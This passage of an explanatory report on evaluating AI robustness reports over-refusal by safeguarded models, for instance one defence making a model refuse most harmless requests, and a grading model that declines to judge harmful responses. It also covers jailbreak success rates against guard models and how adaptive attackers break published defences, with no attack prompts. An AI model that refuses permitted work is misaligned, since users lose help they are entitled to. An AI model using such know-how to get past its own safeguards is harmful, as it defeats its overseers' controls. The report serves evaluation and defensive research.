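The test conditions may partly explain QGuard's result. Li and Zhan compared it with their own method, OutGuard, and in every test QGuard's risk scores separated harmful requests from safe ones no better than chance. OutGuard let 5.5% of the harmful requests through and refused 7.5% of the safe ones. But OutGuard refused 58% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless requests the evaluator used.

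### What replaces clean and adversarial accuracy

For language models, the attack success rate takes the place of adversarial accuracy, and a lower rate is better. But a low rate may just mean that the attack was weak, as a high adversarial accuracy may.

No single measure replaces clean accuracy for language-model safeguards. A safeguard can refuse harmless requests, which the over-refusal rate measures. It can also make the model's answers worse, which lowers scores on ordinary tasks such as maths problems, and it can make every answer slower and more expensive.

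Language-model evaluations have no equivalent of the perturbation budget used for image classifiers. An evaluator can measure an image classifier's worst-case accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, because changes that small don't alter the correct answer. Someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole request, and researchers have no agreed measure of how far the rewritten request may differ from the original. Without one, there is no exact counterpart to true robust accuracy and no equivalent of the grey-square test for detecting a failing attack.

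In practice, the attacker's effort takes the place of the perturbation budget. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One evaluator could report 1% (per attempt) and another 63% (per harmful goal) for the same system, so evaluators should report the number of attempts with the success rate.

Evaluators of language models also lack an easy way to tell whether an attack worked. With images they compare two labels, but with text a person or another model has to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

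Many safeguards are guard models, which are separate language models that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Evaluators usually report a guard's false-negative rate, the share of unsafe text it lets through, and its false-positive rate, the share of safe text it flags. The false-negative rate isn't an attack success rate, because the model may not give a harmful answer to a request that gets past the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocked none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but the model behind it gave harmful answers to only 7% of them.

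### How 18 guard models err

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and final answers that four language models produced in response. Two of the four were edited versions that rarely refuse, which ensured a supply of harmful answers. Three other language models labelled each text by majority vote. The table shows the guards with the best balance between the two kinds of error.

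| Guard model | Text judged | Unsafe text let through | Safe text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final answers | 10.60% | 14.76% |

Most of the others were less balanced. The two ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-positive than false-negative rates. LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-4, the larger LlamaGuard-3, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator could make either group look good by publishing only one of the two rates.

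Wu and colleagues rank the guards by F1. About 45% of the final answers were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every answer would have scored 62%. Four of the 18 guards scored lower.

Even the balanced guards would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a guard with PolyGuard's rates would catch about 90 of them and also flag about 9,100 harmless requests. The safe prompts in TRACE come from a collection of real conversations, so deliberately tricky wording doesn't explain the false alarms.

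The averages also cover ten attack strategies that vary widely in strength. Under the most damaging one, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on final answers fell from 86% to 35%, and PolyGuard-8B's from 84% to 30%. The comparison is rough, since F1 also depends on the share of unsafe answers in each set. But as with image classifiers, averaging over attacks makes a guard look safer than it is.

### What defences cost ordinary users

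Guard models are only one kind of defence. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 11 defences on six small open models from 2024. The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B, counting only full refusals.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but safe requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
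| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Intention analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% |

Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request for harm before answering, has by far the best result in the first column, but it also makes the model refuse most harmless requests. Over-refusal alone isn't enough to measure the damage a defence does. With intention analysis, which makes the model work out the user's purpose first, the model refuses few ordinary requests but solves almost none of the maths problems.

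The perplexity filter, which rejects text that is improbable under a language model, has the reverse problem. It leaves the maths score unchanged but refuses 43% of ordinary requests, and between 43% and 45% on the other five models. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of filter as a default for general-purpose assistants because it takes little compute and preserves task accuracy, but their own refusal figures are a strong argument against doing so.

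SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of each request and combines the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, this increased both delay and energy use by more than 400%, which none of the columns above would show.

The unsafe requests behind the first column were plain ones, with no attempt to get round the defence, so the column isn't an attack success rate. Testing with plain requests understates the effectiveness of some defences and overstates that of others. A perplexity filter, for instance, looks for unnatural text, and a plainly worded request contains none. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a similar filter blocked every prompt from an attack that adds unnatural text and none from an attack that produces fluent text.

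Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed applied seven to Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked the safeguards both individually and together. They took their harmless prompts from two sets, one written to match the harmful prompts and one from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

| Safeguards | Attack success | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
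|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The six extra safeguards lowered attack success by less than a percentage point, which is within the noise, and more than tripled refusals of the matched prompts. These prompts are harder than everyday requests, so refusal rates in normal use would probably be lower. The guard model's 3% attack success rate depends on the attack used. A second attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time.

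Testing the safeguards one by one would have missed many of the refusals. When each of the seven ran alone, 60 of the 100 matched prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23. The additional refusals occurred because some safeguards change the text or instructions that the model receives. As with image classifiers, the clean and adversarial results both have to come from the complete system.

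### Public prompts and new ones

Most evaluators test safeguards on public collections of harmful prompts, which developers can also use for training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

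These two figures aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that lets almost everything through gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it is no worse at catching harmful prompts.

Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, which is enough to estimate how many it caught in each set. The last two columns below are estimates of this kind. They are ranges because the result depends on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts the guard got right. (The sizes Young lists for the separate sources add up to 100 too many, but the totals used here fit the published accuracies.)

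| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

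The top three guards got much worse at catching harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop comes from the mix of prompts. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest drop, may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it classified only 66% of all harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

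The reason for the drop is less clear. The guards may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote the new prompts for this test, made them less explicit than the public ones, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's result. New prompts in the same style as the public ones would help distinguish between the two explanations.

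A set of new prompts is still a fixed test if nobody adapts it to the safeguard. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences had at least substantial success against all of them, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. They recommend the same assumption as for image classifiers, that the attacker knows the defence's design, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power.

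Nasr and colleagues also want evaluations to include human attackers. Gradient attacks on image classifiers find harmful alterations far better than a person could, but skilled people still outperformed automated attacks on language models in 2025. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank defences, because they largely kept each defence's own evaluation procedure.

### When the grader is wrong

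Human testing is expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed used one to grade 8,003 responses, and it refused to judge 240 of them. Most of the refusals were on responses where the attack had worked, probably because a model trained to avoid harmful content is most likely to refuse when the content is harmful. Their strongest attack produced 197 of the 240, and a grading model from another developer judged 152 of those 197 to be successes.

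If an evaluator counts a grader's refusal as a failed attack, the reported success rate will be too low. For this attack, the error would have been 7 to 9 points for every safeguard except the guard model, which had blocked almost everything before the grader saw it. The mistake therefore makes weak safeguards look better without changing the strong one's result.

An evaluator can show the possible effect by giving both extremes. With n attempts, s graded successes and a refusals to judge,

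$$\frac{s}{n}\;\le\;\text{attack success rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+a}{n}$$

assuming the grader was right whenever it did answer. For the undefended model, 28 refusals in 300 attempts give a range of 66% to 75%. The second grader's verdicts put the rate at 74%, near the top of that range.

The grader wasn't always right when it did answer. When given the same prompt twice, it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded in 4.7% of pairs. In a sample of responses from each run, the two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of those they both judged.

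One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, mostly the hardest cases, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels, and using the human labels raised the attack success rate by up to six percentage points per safeguard. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could easily reverse a ranking of safeguards at 72% and 75%.

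If a grader mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the attack's measured success rate can also be too high. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

Two of the guard models in Young's test answered the request instead of labelling it in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. A tally of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts would miss these answers, although answering a harmful request is a worse failure than mislabelling it.

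### Anthropic's reports on its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both clean and adversarial results for the classifiers that guard its Claude models. It reports strong resistance to a range of attacks, including kinds that were new to the classifiers. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

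Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a first check on all traffic and sends about 5.5% to a second classifier. Anthropic tested the system on live traffic for a month in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

The 0.38% figure is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% figure is the share of single queries refused, so the fall from one to the other can't be read as a sevenfold improvement. A ten-query conversation with one refusal could count fully towards the first figure but only as one query in ten towards the second. The computing overheads aren't directly comparable either. The new report's 3.5% is relative to the previous system, while the earlier 23.7% was relative to the model without classifiers.

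Anthropic's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many harmful questions. They found none that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is a clear criterion, which many reports lack, but it leaves out partial successes. An approach that worked fully on seven questions wouldn't have counted, nor would one that drew out a third of the detail on all eight. Whether such answers are dangerous depends on the questions. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried.

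Mistaken refusals make up at most 0.05% of the traffic, and presumably less, since some of the refused queries were likely harmful. But a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from a scientist whose legitimate work resembles a forbidden topic. Refusing all of those queries would raise the overall rate by only 0.01 percentage points, yet make the system useless to those scientists. Outsiders can't check for this because the traffic is private.

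## Writing and judging a complete robustness report

Outsiders can check a robustness claim only if they know which system the evaluator attacked, how, and with what result. The table lists what a report on an image classifier should contain, in order, and what can go wrong if the evaluator leaves an item out.

| Part of the report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the threat model | Nobody can tell which attack would refute the claim |
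| The exact system, with its version and settings | The clean and adversarial figures may come from different systems |
| Clean accuracy with and without the defence | Readers can't see what ordinary users lose |
| Adversarial accuracy for each attack and for all combined | A weak attack or an average can inflate the headline figure |
| Accuracy at a range of budgets | A failing attack can pass for robustness |
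| Attack settings, such as steps, restarts and loss | Readers can't tell a thorough search from a short one |
| Results of the masking checks | The attack may have had no useful gradient |
| The adaptive attack and the reason for choosing it | The defence may only be unfamiliar to older attacks |
| Any certificate, with its distance and radius | Readers may mistake an upper bound for a guarantee |
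| The cost of training and running the defence | A defence that makes every answer ten times slower looks free |
| Limits | Readers may apply the claim to other data or other kinds of alteration |
| Code, weights and altered pictures | Outsiders have to rebuild the system before they can test it |

The list of attacks can be short. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different attacks, each tuned to the defence, over a long table of similar, untuned ones. For example, the basic iterative method is almost the same as PGD without the random starting point, so running both adds little.

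Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a cipher to explain why testing a defence against older attacks isn't enough. ROT13 shifts every letter 13 places, and an attacker reads the message by shifting each letter back 13 places. Shifting the letters 14 places instead defeats that attack but is no more secure, because the attacker can shift them back 14. Similarly, an evaluator who runs only attacks that predate a defence can't tell whether it adds robustness or just breaks those attacks.

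The same problem affects comparisons with earlier work. If a new defence keeps 90% accuracy against fixed attacks and an older one keeps 10% against adaptive attacks, the 80-point difference doesn't show that the new one is better. In 2018 Carlini called this kind of comparison the most common in the literature.

Publishing code and weights saves other researchers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. They ask for the exact model behind the published figures and a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. A company that can't publish its weights can still give them to an independent evaluator such as RobustBench, which accepts models privately and runs its own tests on them. Croce and colleagues mark a result as "unverified" if the developers measured it themselves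 and have not yet supplied the model.

### A specimen report

The report below is invented. Its defence rounds each pixel value to one of 32 levels, then passes the picture to an adversarially trained network.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Any wrong label counts. ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker knows the whole system |
| System | Version 1.2, with the same settings for every figure |
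| Test pictures | 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set, drawn at random and not used to choose any settings |
| Clean accuracy | 88% with the defence, 95% for the same network with ordinary training and no rounding |
| Adversarial accuracy | AutoAttack 56%, adaptive attack 52%, combined 50% |
| Accuracy by budget, adaptive attack | 80% at 2/255, 71% at 4/255, 52% at 8/255, 17% at 16/255, 1% at 32/255, 0% at 0.5 |
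| Settings of the adaptive attack | 200 steps of 1/255, ten random starts, DLR loss. Doubling the steps broke no more pictures |
| Masking checks | The exact gradient is zero. After the repair, a one-step attack left 63%, Square Attack 57% and the adaptive attack 52% |
| Reason for the adaptive attack | Rounding removes the gradient, so the attack uses BPDA |
| Certificate | None |
| Cost | Training takes eight times as long. Rounding adds less than 1% to running time |
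| Limits | CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ only. Combined accuracy ranges from 29% for cats to 71% for cars |
| Released | Code, weights, the 1,000 pictures and their altered versions |

The report should include the range of accuracy across classes because an average can hide a weak class. Croce and colleagues found that the accuracy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models under attack varied widely between classes and was especially poor for deer.

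These results support the following claim:

> Version 1.2 correctly classified 88% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack. Attackers who knew the whole system and changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 lowered this to 50% (95% interval 47% to 53%). A stronger attack could lower it further.

#### What the interval covers

A different random sample of 1,000 pictures would have given a slightly different accuracy. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of pictures, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

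$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx0.031$$

or 3 percentage points. For the clean accuracy of 88% it is 2 points. With only 100 pictures, the margin at 50% would be 10 points, and a margin of 1 point would take about 9,600 pictures.

The interval accounts only for chance in which pictures were sampled, so its lower end, 47%, applies only to the attacks in the report. The upper end also applies to true robust accuracy, which is very probably below 53% on similar pictures. The experiment sets no lower limit on true robust accuracy.

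The overlap between the two attacks gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable pictures both missed. AutoAttack broke 320 of the 880 pictures that the system classified correctly before any attack. The adaptive attack broke 360, including 300 of those 320, or 94%. If it broke the same share of all vulnerable pictures, there would be 384 of them, four more than the 380 that the two attacks broke between them. But a picture that resists one attack is more likely to resist another, so four is probably too low.

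The interval also describes only one trained network. Retraining can change the result by more than 3 points, as it did for the two TRADES networks that differed only in their random seed, so a claim about a training method needs results from several networks.

#### The attack success rate

The attacks flipped 380 of the 880 pictures, an attack success rate of 43%. The report should give both counts because the names for these measures vary. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing library, defines "robust" performance over all samples and "adversarial" performance over those the model classified correctly before the attack. By these definitions, the specimen has 50% robust accuracy and 57% adversarial accuracy (500/880).

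HEART also suggests using the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy as an indicator of robustness. Under its definitions, the gap is a share of 1,000 pictures minus a share of 880, which gives 31 points even though the attacks flipped 38 of every 100 pictures. For the classifier that always answers "cat", the gap would be 10% minus 100%, or −90 points.

#### Whether the rounding helps

The 50% is the complete system's accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how much the rounding contributes. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing parts of a defence and attacking what remains. Suppose the evaluator removes the rounding and attacks the same adversarially trained network, which keeps 49% accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures.

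If the two results came from separate samples, the margin on their one-point difference would be 4.4 points. Using the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, because only pictures on which the systems disagree affect the difference. Say that 45 pictures survive only with the rounding and 35 survive only without it. With b = 45 and c = 35, the difference and its margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}=0.010\qquad\qquad\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx0.018$$

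The rounding might therefore raise accuracy by up to 2.8 points or lower it by up to 0.8, so the evaluator can't claim that it helps. This calculation needs the result for each picture, which is another reason to publish those results. Each system's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, so even a clear difference could arise because the attack on one system was better.

### A weak report on the same system

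Another evaluator could describe the same experiment in one sentence: "Our defence withstands 64% of state-of-the-art attacks on CIFAR-10." The figure is correct, since the system classified 880 images correctly before the attack and still classified 560 of them (64%) correctly under AutoAttack.

The choice of denominator accounts for 8 of the 14 points between this figure and the specimen's 50%, and leaving out the adaptive attack accounts for the other 6. A reader can't correct for either choice without the clean accuracy and the adaptive result. A system with 50% clean accuracy could also "withstand 64%" of attacks while being right only 32% of the time under attack.

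The reader also could not learn that rounding had removed the gradient AutoAttack relies on. The sentence gives no budget, although accuracy under the adaptive attack ranges from 80% at 2/255 to 17% at 16/255. It also gives no sample size, so the margin of error could be 3 points or 10. Finally, it credits "our defence" with the result but doesn't mention that an ordinary adversarially trained network does about as well.

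### How to judge a report

It saves time to start with the omissions that would make the remaining details irrelevant.

1. **Write the claim as one sentence.** It needs a system, a set of pictures, an accuracy, a distance, a budget and the attacker's knowledge. If the report doesn't contain all of these, the claim is void, because no experiment could refute it.
2. **Check that the figures belong together.** Clean and adversarial accuracy should come from the same system, settings and pictures. If they don't, any claim about the trade-off is void. If clean accuracy is missing, the adversarial figure can still be correct, but it doesn't show whether the system is worth using.
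3. **Look for impossible results.** Examples are accuracy that rises with the budget or stays above chance at a budget of 0.5. Unless the evaluator repaired the attack and ran it again, the claim is void.
4. **Find what is new in the defence and see whether an attack targeted it.** If every attack ignored a new detector or preprocessing step, the evaluator has no basis for claiming robustness against someone who knows about it.
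5. **Check how hard the evaluator tried.** Few steps, a single starting point, a small sample or missing settings weaken the claim. So do separate averages for each attack, which leave the combined figure unknown.
6. **Test some of the altered pictures.** With the code and weights, a reader can confirm that the pictures stay within the budget and that the system gives the reported answers.

A reported accuracy can still be useful when the robustness claim based on it fails. If a valid attack left 71% accuracy, then 71% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the report has not shown that the true figure is close to it.

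Carlini and colleagues are stricter about some of these omissions, listing missing code and attack settings among the severe flaws that can invalidate a claim. Missing code can be a good reason not to rely on a result, even though it doesn't make the result wrong, because an outsider may need weeks to check the result without it.

#### Why a checklist isn't enough

The procedure above is a starting point, and following it mechanically would be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues begin their own checklist of severe flaws by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly, and they describe its items as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. A completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy them all, although it was one of the strongest defences of the time.

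This follows from how they compiled the list. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have exposed the mistake. The checklist therefore records the mistakes known as of 18 February 2019, and they expected the common ones to change. The dummy-class defence, for example, makes AutoAttack overestimate robustness in a way that researchers hadn't seen in 2019.

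An evaluator can also complete an item without learning anything from it. For example, the checklist recommends at least one gradient-free attack, but the failure of such an attack against a randomised defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Evaluators learn more by asking which mistake each item could expose, whether their evaluation could contain that mistake, and whether the test would work on the defence.

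### When a later attack lowers the figure

Suppose another team publishes a new attack that leaves the specimen system with 41% accuracy. The evaluator should first check that the attack stays within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness only to ℓ2 alterations of length up to 1.5. Adversarial examples with a small ℓ∞ distance may be useful to know about, but they refute that claim only if they also fall within the ℓ2 bound. The report should list a result from outside the threat model under its limits and leave the headline figure unchanged.

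If the attack is valid, the evaluator combines it with the earlier attacks picture by picture. Say that 390 of the 1,000 pictures survive all three. The corrected entry would then read:

> Adversarial accuracy is 39% (95% interval 36% to 42%), corrected from 50% after a new attack [date, link to the attack].

Clean accuracy stays at 88%, and the attack success rate rises from 43% to 56% (490/880). The evaluator also has to recheck any conclusion that relied on the old figure. With an adversarial accuracy of 39%, the system would be ten points worse than the same network without rounding, unless the new attack also lowers that network's 49%. The evaluator has to run the new attack on both before comparing them again.

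When a later attack lowers a defence's accuracy, papers that cite the defence should use the new figure. If a paper reported 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want later work to report 80%, because "the original result is wrong". The old figure may still accurately record how the defence performed against the first attacks, so the report can include it as history, but not as an estimate of robustness.

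There are several ways to make a correction visible. RobustBench notes which evaluation lowered a model's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure. The web page for the NIST terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues lists dated corrections, including a corrected file on 1 April 2025 and a notice on 3 June about an error that NIST planned to fix later. Carlini kept his 2018 advice online but added a prominent notice that it is out of date and linked to the longer guide that replaced it.

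A report may have no corrections only because nobody has tried to refute it. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. RobustML, a website that collected robustness claims, relied on outsiders to submit attacks, and Croce and colleagues found that outsiders didn't submit them often enough. It therefore helps to list independent attempts to break the system, including those that failed.

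### What official documents ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act's *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy level and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

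The Act uses "robustness" differently from the research literature. Article 15 discusses it mainly as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", but doesn't specify an attack, distance, budget or minimum accuracy. The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so these details may come later.

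The duty to declare accuracy might alone allow the provider of a system like the specimen to publish the 88% and omit the 50%. Article 13 of the Act makes this omission harder to defend because it also requires the instructions to cover the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to communicate performance without misleading statements. Recitals guide how courts read a law but create no duties.

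None of these requirements applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

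The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is not legally binding, but it gives more specific advice on evaluation. It describes results from different papers as "routinely incomparable" because they rest on different assumptions and methods. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves and measure accuracy and robustness together.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on a Pareto plot, with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. A defence with 90% clean and 52% adversarial accuracy would beat the specimen's 88% and 50% on both measures. One with 92% and 45% would have higher clean accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy, so the plot alone wouldn't show which to choose. If all errors are equally harmful, the formula for accuracy in use gives that defence the higher score as long as attackers alter fewer than 44% of inputs. NIST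 doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.
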